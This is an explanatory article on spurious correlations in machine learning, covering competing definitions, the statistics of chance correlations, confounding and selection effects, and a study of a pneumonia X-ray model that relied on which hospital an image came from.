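# Spurious correlations in machine learning: why they fail to transfer across datasets and how people detect them

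## What is a spurious correlation?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a property of the data and the answer a model should give. The association holds in the data at hand but is not part of the task. A model that relies on it scores well where it holds and fails where it is missing or reversed. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the field's stock example. Photographs mostly show camels in deserts and cows on pasture, so a model that learns from them to tell the two animals apart can end up relying on the colour of the ground and mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

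Researchers study the problem under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and simplicity bias, and have found it in much more than animal photographs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality to diagnose pneumonia or dementia. It also lists image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a sheet-metal manufacturing model that predicted product quality from production speed when it should have used the forces on the metal.

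### Training and testing

For example, suppose a dataset D holds 1,000 photographs of dogs, half of them huskies. Each photograph has a label, either "husky" or "other". A feature is any property of the photograph that a model could use to predict the label, such as the shape of the muzzle, the thickness of the coat or the number of white pixels in the bottom half of the frame. Every husky in D stands on snow, and every other dog stands on grass. A second dataset, D', comes from somewhere else, and some of its huskies stand on grass.

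A model is a function f that takes a photograph x and returns a prediction. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Training means choosing θ so that the average error on the data is as small as possible. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, gives the standard rule, which amounts to this:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of photographs, yᵢ is the label of photograph xᵢ, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for which part of a photograph the model uses to make its prediction.

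One possible rule, the coat rule, labels a dog a husky if it is large, fluffy and wolf-like. Another, the snow rule, labels it a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. Both are right about all 1,000 photographs in D, so both have an average error of zero and the formula gives no reason to choose between them. As Bell and Wang point out, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which of them the procedure finds.

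Developers hold back some data to check whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. They might train on 800 of the photographs and test on the remaining 200. A model that had only memorised the 800 would do badly on the 200. But the 200 come from the same collection, so the huskies among them also stand on snow, and the snow rule classifies all 200 photographs correctly. If D' contains 100 huskies, 40 of them on grass, the snow rule misses those 40, while the coat rule still finds all 100. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called distribution shift, and a held-out test from D does not detect it. Most people would have preferred the coat rule from the start, even without knowing what a husky looks like, but the average error does not measure that preference.

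The correlation between snow and huskies is a fact about D, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Snow is the spurious feature here, and the animal's build and coat are the intended features. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from a spurious feature. *UNMASK* notes that a trained model may exploit only some of the spurious correlations in its training data, so finding one in the data does not show that the model uses it.

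### A horse and some bones

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), opens with Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. He was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead places the cue in the questioners' faces, and reports that Hans could not answer when he could not see a face. The parallel with the huskies is fairly close. New sums from a visible questioner were like held-out tests from the same dataset, and Hans could pass any number of them, but hiding the questioner's face was like changing the dataset.

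The statistician Karl Pearson used the term "spurious correlation" in the title of an 1897 paper on the measurement of organs. G. Udny Yule's early textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains what Pearson meant with an example. Someone measures three bones in many human skeletons, then groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the measurements in each group are unrelated. If they then divide two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will correlate, probably at close to 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

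The shared divisor produces this. Where the third bone happens to be small, both ratios come out large, and where it is large, both come out small. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the coefficients of variation of the three bones, that is, the standard deviation of each divided by its mean. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so for small variations the relative variance of the first ratio is about v₁² + v₃² and that of the second about v₂² + v₃². The only part they have in common is v₃². The correlation is therefore roughly

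r = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

If all three bones vary equally, the formula gives v²/2v², or 0.5. An exercise in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives Pearson's figures for variation in certain skulls: 3.89 per cent in breadth, 3.50 in height and 3.24 in length. If breadth and height are each divided by length, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between two ratios whose numerators are unrelated.

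Pearson applied the word "spurious" to mixtures of different groups as well as to ratios. In a passage reproduced in *PEARSON'S SHOCK*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he wrote that a mixture will show a correlation even if there is none within any of the groups, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious". Yule (1926) later gave another example, a correlation of 0.95 between the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the standardised death rate from 1866 to 1911. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the following century.

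The correlation in Pearson's bone example is reproducible. Anyone who reshuffles the bones and divides again will get nearly the same number, as long as the bones vary in the same way. Only the inference of a biological connection was spurious. The original spurious correlation therefore doesn't fit a definition of the term as a pattern that fails to carry over to new data.

### Is "not causal" enough?

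Statisticians now mostly call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or because a third factor, a confounder, influences both variables. Bell and Wang explain "causal" with a popular test, which is to change one variable and see whether the other changes with it. Some machine-learning researchers use "spurious" the same way. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, defines a spurious correlation as a statistical association that reflects no real causal relationship.

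The statistical definition is clear, but it counts some very dependable correlations as spurious. The phase of the moon governs both the tidal range (the difference between high and low water) and the brightness of the night. Brightness and tidal range are therefore related, although neither affects the other. The relationship is curved, since the tidal range is large at both new moon and full moon, but Bell and Wang count any observed relationship as a correlation. This one is spurious by the statistical definition, yet it reflects a stable natural phenomenon, and they grant that a model that predicted the tide from the night's peak brightness might do reasonably well.

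The definition has a worse problem with the huskies. Suppose the labels in D come from the dogs' pedigree papers. A dog's breed then determines both its label and its coat, so pixels that show thick fur correlate with the label "husky" without causing it. Editing the photograph to give the dog a smooth coat, or to replace the snow with grass, would not change the pedigree or the label. The definition therefore counts both the fur and the snow as spurious, which doesn't help a developer who wants the model to use the fur and ignore the snow.

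Whether the causal test separates fur from snow depends on how the dataset was labelled. Labels often come from people who look at the photograph, and for them a change in the fur might well change the label. The test then does separate the two, provided the labellers ignore the background. If the labels come from pedigree records instead, changing the fur in the photograph would not change the label, so the test treats fur the same way as snow. Yet nobody thinks that what a husky classifier should look at depends on where the labels came from.

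Causal diagrams can get around the problem, but they require an assumption about what the task is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws one for telling landbirds from waterbirds, in which a bird's appearance and abilities cause both its surroundings and its classification. Under that assumption, the background is merely correlated with the label, while the bird's own characteristics determine it. This is the intended result, but whoever draws the diagram has to supply the assumption that the bird's characteristics determine the label, which is part of defining the task.

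*Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on methods for locating concepts inside a model, loosens the causal requirement by calling a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Snow is spurious under this definition because a dog can be a husky without standing in snow. Unfortunately, the definition also covers thick fur, because shaving a husky doesn't change its breed.

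Some reliable correlations are not causal, and causal relationships, though often reliable, can also fail to transfer. If A causes B and B causes C, then A influences C and can be used to predict it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that this prediction becomes unreliable once something external sets the value of C.

### Four other things researchers mean

Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers on spurious correlations and analysed 65 of them in depth. They found that machine-learning researchers rarely discuss causal relationships directly. When researchers call a correlation spurious, they usually mean one of four things: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it is harmful.

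A single correlation is often spurious in all of these senses, which is probably why the field has managed with a loosely defined word. In 2018 Zech and colleagues examined a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, a model that relies on it may fail at a fourth hospital, no physician would diagnose pneumonia that way, and a wrong diagnosis could injure someone.

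A feature can be called spurious because it is irrelevant to the label, but what counts as irrelevant depends on which labels the dataset has. Flowers often appear next to insects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and one group of researchers judged the flowers spurious because they are not part of the insect. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture of a person posing with a freshly caught tench. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. If "angler" were added, the person in the same picture would become relevant too.

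The complaint about generalising looks more objective because researchers can measure accuracy on new data, but the result depends on which data they choose. For any correlation, one can imagine a dataset in which it fails. The coat rule would fail if a kennel clipped its huskies smooth, just as the snow rule fails when the husky is on a lawn. As Bell and Wang note, every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold in every conceivable dataset. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes in the data matter, and some restrict the requirement to "natural" shifts or "real-world" scenarios without being able to say exactly which those are. A correlation can also pass any realistic test of this kind without being causal, as night brightness does in the tide example.

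Calling a correlation spurious because people wouldn't rely on it can rule out useful signals. This standard does capture some odd model behavior. Image classifiers, for example, tend to go by texture, such as an animal's skin or fur, where people go by shape. But it would also count a real sign of disease as spurious if the sign were too faint for any radiologist to notice. Developers of medical systems often hope to do better than doctors, and finding such signs may be the whole point of the system. Bell and Wang add that nobody has a complete account of human vision to use as the benchmark, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.

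Of the criteria for calling a correlation spurious, harm differs most clearly from the others. Online abuse does target minority groups disproportionately, and Bell and Wang accept the link between mentions of those groups and toxic language as true and stable. The correlation generalises, but a moderation system that relies on it will still harm people by flagging innocent posts that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is roughly the reverse case. Women make up 95 per cent of its blond subjects, so models that classify hair colour tend to infer gender and use that as well. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, yet a wrong guess about hair colour is unlikely to do much harm through stereotyping.

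Two of these standards can conflict on the same task. A program that screens job applications should perhaps judge candidates as a good recruiter would, but a program that faithfully reproduced human recruiters' judgements would also reproduce their prejudices. Amazon's experimental screening tool marked down women's résumés after training on résumés that came mostly from men.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" and rarely a property of the data. That seems right about whether a correlation is spurious, but too strong if applied to the correlation itself. Two people with opposite purposes can count the photographs in the dataset D and agree on how often snow and huskies appear together. Whether the model ought to use that correlation depends on their purposes.

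### A working definition

*UNMASK* avoids the question of purpose by using a purely statistical definition: an attribute a is spuriously correlated with a label y if P(y | a) ≠ P(y) in the training data, that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In D, half the dogs are huskies, but all the dogs on snow are, so knowing that a dog is on snow raises the probability that it is a husky from 0.5 to 1. Knowing that it has a husky's build and coat raises the probability by the same amount, so the definition counts those features as spurious too. The formula can find candidates, but someone still has to decide which ones are spurious.

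Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and appears in more than one class. For example, snow might appear behind huskies and some malamutes, so a model that relies on snow gets those malamutes wrong. This definition fits the many benchmarks in which a minority of examples break the pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, replying to an earlier edition of the survey, objects that a spurious correlation can also be perfect, and that its strength should not decide whether it is spurious. In D, snow appears only behind huskies and predicts the label without error, so a strict reading of the definition would not count this correlation as spurious, even though it clearly is. A more generous reading is that snow fails to predict the label in general, outside D, and Ye and colleagues do say elsewhere that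 such correlations are "spurious" because they tend to change when real-world data shift. But that reading again requires deciding which data count.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, regardless of the correlation's strength or origin. Below, "spurious correlation" has this sense and refers to an association that holds in the data at hand but is not part of what the task is about. This definition is closest to irrelevance among Bell and Wang's four complaints.

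The main reason for choosing this definition is that it leaves the interesting questions open. If "spurious" meant "fails on new data", spurious correlations would fail to transfer by definition, and there would be nothing to explain. With this definition, some transfer and some do not, and we can ask why. People may or may not be good at spotting these correlations, and we could not test this if the definition depended on what people would use.

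Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so somebody has to specify the task first. In the bird example, if a developer wanted to classify the birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the intended feature and the shape of the bird would be the spurious one. Similarly, the brightness of the night predicts the tide equally well for a harbour master and a physicist. It is a good feature for the harbour master, who only wants a forecast, but a spurious one for the physicist, who wants a model of what moves the water.

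## How does chance alone produce a strong correlation?

Two unrelated properties are rarely exactly uncorrelated in a sample. The difference between the correlation in a sample and the correlation in the wider population is called sampling error. Bell and Wang give the example of the phase of the moon and air quality, which seem related in one set of measurements but not in a new sample.

The size of the error depends on the number of examples. Suppose a developer has n photographs of dogs and records something that has nothing to do with breed, such as whether the file name ends in an even digit. Rescale this feature and the label so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then the average, over all the photographs, of the feature multiplied by the label. If the two are unrelated, each product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the average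 of n independent products has a variance of 1/n. The correlation therefore varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

1/√n

The typical size of a chance correlation across n photographs is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 photographs. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of the correlation between two independent quantities that each follow a bell curve. The squared correlation has a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. Its mean is 1/(n − 1), so the approximation is off by about half a per cent at n = 100. A developer who checked only the file names would see a correlation beyond 0.3, in either direction, in about one of every 400 sets of 100 photographs.

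### Searching many features

Training procedures have far more than one feature to choose from. Among 10,000 features that have nothing to do with the label, about 25 will pass 0.3 in a sample of 100 photographs. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how large the largest correlation tends to be. For p independent features, all unrelated to the label, their result puts it at roughly

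√((2 ln p − ln ln p) / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 features the numerator is about 16.2, so the largest correlation in 100 photographs is about 0.4. The feature that reaches it is simply the one with the largest sampling error out of 10,000. A fresh sample of 100 photographs brings a fresh error, so the same feature falls back to 0, give or take 0.1.

Adding examples lowers the largest chance correlation much more than adding features raises it. With a million features instead of 10,000, the largest correlation rises only from 0.4 to about 0.5, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features. With 10,000 features but 10,000 photographs instead of 100, it drops to 0.04. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* notes that, for a fixed number of examples, the largest correlation can still get close to 1 if the number of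 features grows without limit. But with 10,000 photographs, getting back to 0.4 would take more than 10³⁰⁰ unrelated features.

In a large dataset, a strong correlation between the label and one simple feature is rarely due to chance. In dataset D, snow matched the label in all 1,000 photographs. A random yes/no feature would do that with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so even a search through as many simple features as anyone could realistically test would be very unlikely to find such a match by chance. The way people took or collected the photographs must be the reason the huskies appear on snow.

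The two cases also differ on a held-out test. The snow rule passed on the 200 photographs held back from D. A feature that matched the label by chance in the 800 training photographs would have a correlation with the label of about 0, give or take 0.07, in the other 200. A model that relied on that feature would do about as well as guessing on those 200, provided nobody had used them to pick the feature.

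### Small groups and combinations of features

A large dataset can contain very small groups. Suppose a medical dataset covers 10,000 patients, of whom only ten come from one clinic. A random yes/no feature matches one patient's diagnosis with probability 1/2, and all ten diagnoses with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 such features, about ten will match all ten patients. A model flexible enough to learn a separate rule for that clinic could learn any of about ten rules that fit these patients perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones.

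Holding out test data doesn't help much here. If the developer trains on eight of the patients and tests on the other two, about 39 features match the label in training. A quarter of those, again about ten, also match it in testing.

Rare classes have a similar problem. Suppose ten of 10,000 dog photographs show otterhounds. About ten of 10,000 random yes-or-no features will be "yes" for every otterhound. Each will also be "yes" for about half of the other dogs, so its correlation with the label across the whole dataset is only about 0.03, and it is nearly useless alone. But about ten more features will be "no" for every otterhound, and a model can combine all 20. A rule that requires all 20 features to match accepts every otterhound in the dataset, while any other dog has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The rule is therefore almost certain to classify all 10,000 photographs correctly,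 but because the features are random, a new otterhound also has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Combining features makes a chance match with the label more likely because there are so many possible combinations. The birthday problem shows the same effect. In a room of 23 people, the chance that a particular person shares a birthday with someone else is only about 6 per cent, but the chance that any two people share one is just over half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, 10,000 yes/no features form about 50 million pairs, and each pair gives a new yes/no feature, such as whether the two values agree. By chance alone, we can expect at least one single feature to match the label perfectly on up to 13 examples, and at least one feature made from a pair to do so on up to 25.

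Models also combine features in weighted sums. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) considers the correlation between one variable and the best weighted sum of any four irrelevant ones. Fan and colleagues approximate the square of this correlation by adding the squared correlations of the best individual features. With 100 photographs and 10,000 unrelated features, this gives a correlation of about 0.75 for the best four, although the approximation is probably too high with so few examples. With 10,000 photographs, it gives only about 0.075.

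Fan and colleagues took the activity of one gene in 90 people and used LASSO, a standard method for selecting features, to find predictors among 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. The method picked 25, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones. Even a correlation this high could arise by chance, because there are more than 10⁹¹ ways to choose 25 measurements from 47,292 and only 90 people to check them against. Fan and colleagues therefore propose comparing such a result with the best correlations that any 25 measurements would achieve if the gene's activity were pure noise. They regard the discovery as spurious if it does not beat 90 or 95 per cent of those noise results.

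### Nonsense correlations between time series

The 1/√n rule assumes that the examples are independent, which successive points in a time series usually aren't. Yule's correlation of 0.95 between Church of England marriages and the death rate came from 46 annual figures. If those figures had been independent, correlations arising by chance would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15, putting 0.95 more than six standard deviations from zero. Yule pointed out that such a correlation would be significant by the ordinary test, and asked how these "nonsense-correlations" arise.

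One reason is that any two quantities with steady trends will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), a blog post about Yule's paper, explains that both of his series fell over the period, so they started high and ended low together. In an example from the teaching text *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, GDP accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in baseball attendance, but changes in GDP account for only 0.5 per cent of the variation in changes in attendance.

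Series with no built-in trend can mislead in the same way. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step that is equally likely to be up or down. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated independent random walks 50 steps long and tested whether one was related to another. The usual test should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, but it gave one in 76 per cent of cases. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the rate rose to 96 per cent. When they tested the individual steps instead of the running totals, the rates fell to 8 per cent with one explanatory series and 6 per cent with five. They recommended working with the changes between successive values whenever those values are highly correlated, though they did not think this would cure every case.

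The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long the walks get, according to earlier work cited by Zhu and Xie (2026) in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*. Each step shifts every later value, so extra points are far from being independent observations. A long walk shrunk to the size of a short one also looks statistically the same, so the spread of correlations doesn't change. Rank correlations have the same problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, calculate limiting standard deviations of about 0.47 for Spearman's rank correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's. Random walks are an extreme case, however. For series with a shorter memory, chance correlations shrink towards zero as the series get longer, according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation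 for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021).

A common check for chance is to shuffle one variable many times and see how often the shuffled data correlate as strongly as the real data. This fails for random walks because shuffling destroys the dependence between successive points that made the correlation large. Zhu and Xie studied this check with distance correlation, a measure that detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. They proved that the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as independent walks get longer.

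The same problem can affect a collection of photographs, such as 10,000 photographs of only 100 dogs. For a feature that stays with the dog, such as the colour of its collar, the number of independent examples is closer to 100 than to 10,000. The largest chance correlation among 10,000 such features would again be near 0.4. Holding out a random fifth of the photographs would not reveal this, since most of the dogs would appear in both the training set and the test set.

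### Must a very large database contain spurious correlations?

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue that more data can make the problem of chance correlations worse. They were responding to the idea, promoted by a former editor of *Wired*, that correlations in enormous databases could replace scientific theories. Their argument uses Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

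For example, any party of six people includes either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. One guest, Ann, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or all three are strangers to one another. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed if she is a stranger to three.

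A related theorem shows that every long enough string of digits contains equal digits at equal spacing, however many are required, even if the string came from coin tosses. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equal spacing, but every string of nine 0s and 1s has them. Calude and Longo conclude that a large enough database must contain regularities that come from its size alone. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and argue that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious in this sense.

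The theorems are correct, but the patterns they guarantee are of little use to a model trained on the whole dataset. Three equal digits among nine, for example, don't help predict the other six. Training minimises the average error over all n examples, and the correlation of any one unrelated feature across those examples shrinks as 1/√n. More data makes a strong chance correlation across the whole dataset more likely only if it means more features, not more examples.

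These patterns also appear by chance in far less data than Ramsey theory needs to guarantee them. One example is ten identical digits at equal spacing in a string of 0s and 1s. A random string of 100 digits contains about one such pattern on average. Calude and Longo quote a conjectured bound that is much lower than the proven one, but even that bound guarantees the pattern only in strings of about 10³⁰ digits.

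Calude and Longo's claim that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious depends on counting every possible database equally. Nearly all possible databases are noise, but the ones people collect are not a random selection from them. Calude and Longo report that compression programs shrink files to about 86 per cent of their original size on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits would shrink that much with a probability below 10⁻⁸². The files people keep are therefore very unlike random strings, so a count of all possible strings gives little idea of what share of the correlations in real data is spurious.

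Their definition of "spurious" also doesn't distinguish snow from thick fur, because either could match the label by chance in a randomly generated dataset. Their argument is more useful for small groups like the clinic's ten patients. A dataset of 10,000 examples contains far more groups of ten than a dataset of 100, so a model that can learn a separate rule for any of them has more chance patterns to learn.

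## Why does a correlation hold in one dataset and not in another?

If the photographers behind dataset D took another 10,000 pictures in the same way, snow would predict "husky" as well as before, whereas a chance correlation would shrink towards zero. The snow correlation might weaken only if the photographs came from a different place or time, or were taken with a different instrument or procedure. Whether it does depends on what links the feature to the label.

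A feature and a label may be correlated because a third factor influences both, or because the rule for admitting cases to the dataset favours some combinations of the two. The people and machines that collect and label the data may also leave traces that correlate with the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a random sample of birds would show that correlation. But if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, it correlates with the label only in that dataset.

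### Common causes

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model that reads a product review and predicts whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews also collect more helpful votes. With arrows running from cause to effect, the diagram is

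positive tone ← type of product → helpful votes

Tone and votes correlate even though neither affects the other, because the type of product is a confounder that affects both. For example, a positive review is more likely to be about a book.

The strength of the correlation depends on the mix of products. Suppose 80 per cent of book reviews are positive and 60 per cent get a helpful vote, against 40 and 20 per cent of clothing reviews, and that tone and votes are unrelated within each type. If p is the share of reviews that are about books, the covariance between tone and votes is

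p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.6 − 0.2)

With equal numbers of book and clothing reviews, this gives a correlation of about 0.17. The correlation falls to about 0.04 if 95 per cent of the reviews are about books, and to zero in a shop that sells only books, even though reviewers and voters behave the same way in all three cases. If clothing reviews got more votes than book reviews in another shop, the last bracket would be negative and the correlation would reverse.

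### Selection

With a selection effect, the arrows point the other way. The feature and the label both influence whether a case enters the dataset:

husky → photograph kept ← snow

Suppose a picture editor has 400 photographs of dogs. Half show huskies and half show snow, and the two are unrelated, so there are 100 photographs of each of the four combinations. The editor throws away the 100 that show neither a husky nor snow. All 100 remaining photographs without snow show huskies, but only 100 of the 200 with snow do. In this collection, snow is evidence against a husky, the reverse of the correlation in D.

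Each trait is present in 2/3 of the remaining photographs, and both are present in 1/3. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − (2/3)², or −1/9. The variance of each trait is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5.

Other selection rules give other results. The odds ratio compares the odds of a husky on snow with the odds of a husky elsewhere, and equals 1 when the two traits are unrelated. If they are unrelated before selection, the odds ratio afterwards is

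(s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

where s₁₁ is the probability of keeping a photograph with both traits, s₀₀ the probability of keeping one with neither, and the other two cover photographs with only one. The editor never keeps a photograph with neither, so the ratio is 0. A rule that favours photographs with both or neither pushes the ratio above 1 and creates a positive correlation. If each trait simply multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed amount, the ratio stays at 1. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, describe the same three outcomes. "Collider bias" is the epidemiologists' name for this effect, because the two arrows collide at the variable that decides selection.

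Even data collection that looks reasonable can create a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score in the dataset, but the prediction will fail for films in general. In an invented example from *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, students who search 10,000 patient charts find no association between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Other students search only the rheumatology clinic's charts and conclude that gout might protect against arthritis. Either disease can bring a patient to the clinic, so a clinic patient without gout is more likely to have something else, such as arthritis. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a real claim, based on autopsies, that arteriosclerosis and cancer are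 negatively correlated. Different risks of death could produce that correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

Griffith and colleagues discuss a correlation that changed with the sample. Researchers used a British symptom-tracking app to ask whether people who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were more likely to report COVID-19. An early, smaller batch of data gave an odds ratio above four, but in a later batch, people who took the drug were only about twice as likely to report the disease. Among people who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drug looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups. People who take the drug may worry more about their health and so be more willing to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to record them.

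### Traces of collection and labelling

Sometimes the source itself leaves a mark on the data. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest scans with the hospital's own mark in the corner. At hospital A, 40 per cent of the patients are ill, and at hospital B, 2 per cent are. The diagram looks like the one for book reviews, except that the common cause is now the source:

mark in the corner ← hospital → patient's illness

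A model could ignore the lungs and give every scan from A a score of 1 and every scan from B a score of 0. A common measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

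The pooled data contain 420 ill patients, 400 of them at A, and 1,580 healthy patients, 980 of them at B. These make 663,600 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The model ranks 392,000 of the pairs correctly, because the ill patient is at A and the healthy one at B. It ties on the 259,600 pairs in which both patients are at the same hospital. The AUC is therefore

(392,000 + 259,600/2) / 663,600 ≈ 0.79

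Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. If the hospitals later swapped specialities, so that B had the 40 per cent, the same model would have an AUC of about 0.21 on the pooled data.

Text also carries traces of the people who write it. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) analyses text classification where the label correlates with a known attribute, such as the caregiver, and this correlation may change arbitrarily at test time. For example, if one nurse works mostly in intensive care, the abbreviations she prefers will predict severe illness until she changes wards. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also mentions models that judged the sentiment of a text from its stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of".

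The habits of the people who produce the labelled examples can have the same effect. Suppose researchers want a model to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and pay people to write the second sentence of each pair. An easy way to contradict "The dog is asleep" is to write "The dog is not asleep". If "not" appears in 60 per cent of the contradictions and 10 per cent of the other sentences, and half the pairs are contradictions, a model can look for "not" and be right about 86 per cent of the sentences that contain it, without reading the first sentence at all. The diagram for this case is a chain:

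label → writer's habit → the word "not"

The correlation between "not" and contradiction is causal, since the instruction to write a contradiction made the writer add "not". It can still disappear if the next group of writers has different instructions.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a pattern in real data much like the one in the two-hospital example. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent at Indiana.

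They rebuilt an existing pneumonia model, CheXNet, and trained it on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. They kept Indiana's X-rays for testing. At the other two hospitals, no patient appeared in both the training data and the test data. The AUCs that Zech and colleagues measured were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
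|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's. Most of the difference probably comes from pairs of patients at different hospitals, which a model can often rank correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

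Models did significantly better on new patients from their own training hospitals than on outside patients in three of five comparisons. The two exceptions were single-hospital models tested at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop. The joint model, trained on pooled data, scored highest of the three models at Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. So there is no sign that pooling the hospitals' data made the model worse for Indiana's patients, but it did make the internal test a much poorer guide to how the model would do there.

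To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall rate at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5 per cent at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test but 0.641 at Indiana. The opposite imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683, and milder imbalances gave results in between. This is good evidence that the models used information about the hospital when it helped to predict the label. The rise on the pooled test is more certain than the fall at Indiana, again because Indiana had so few cases.

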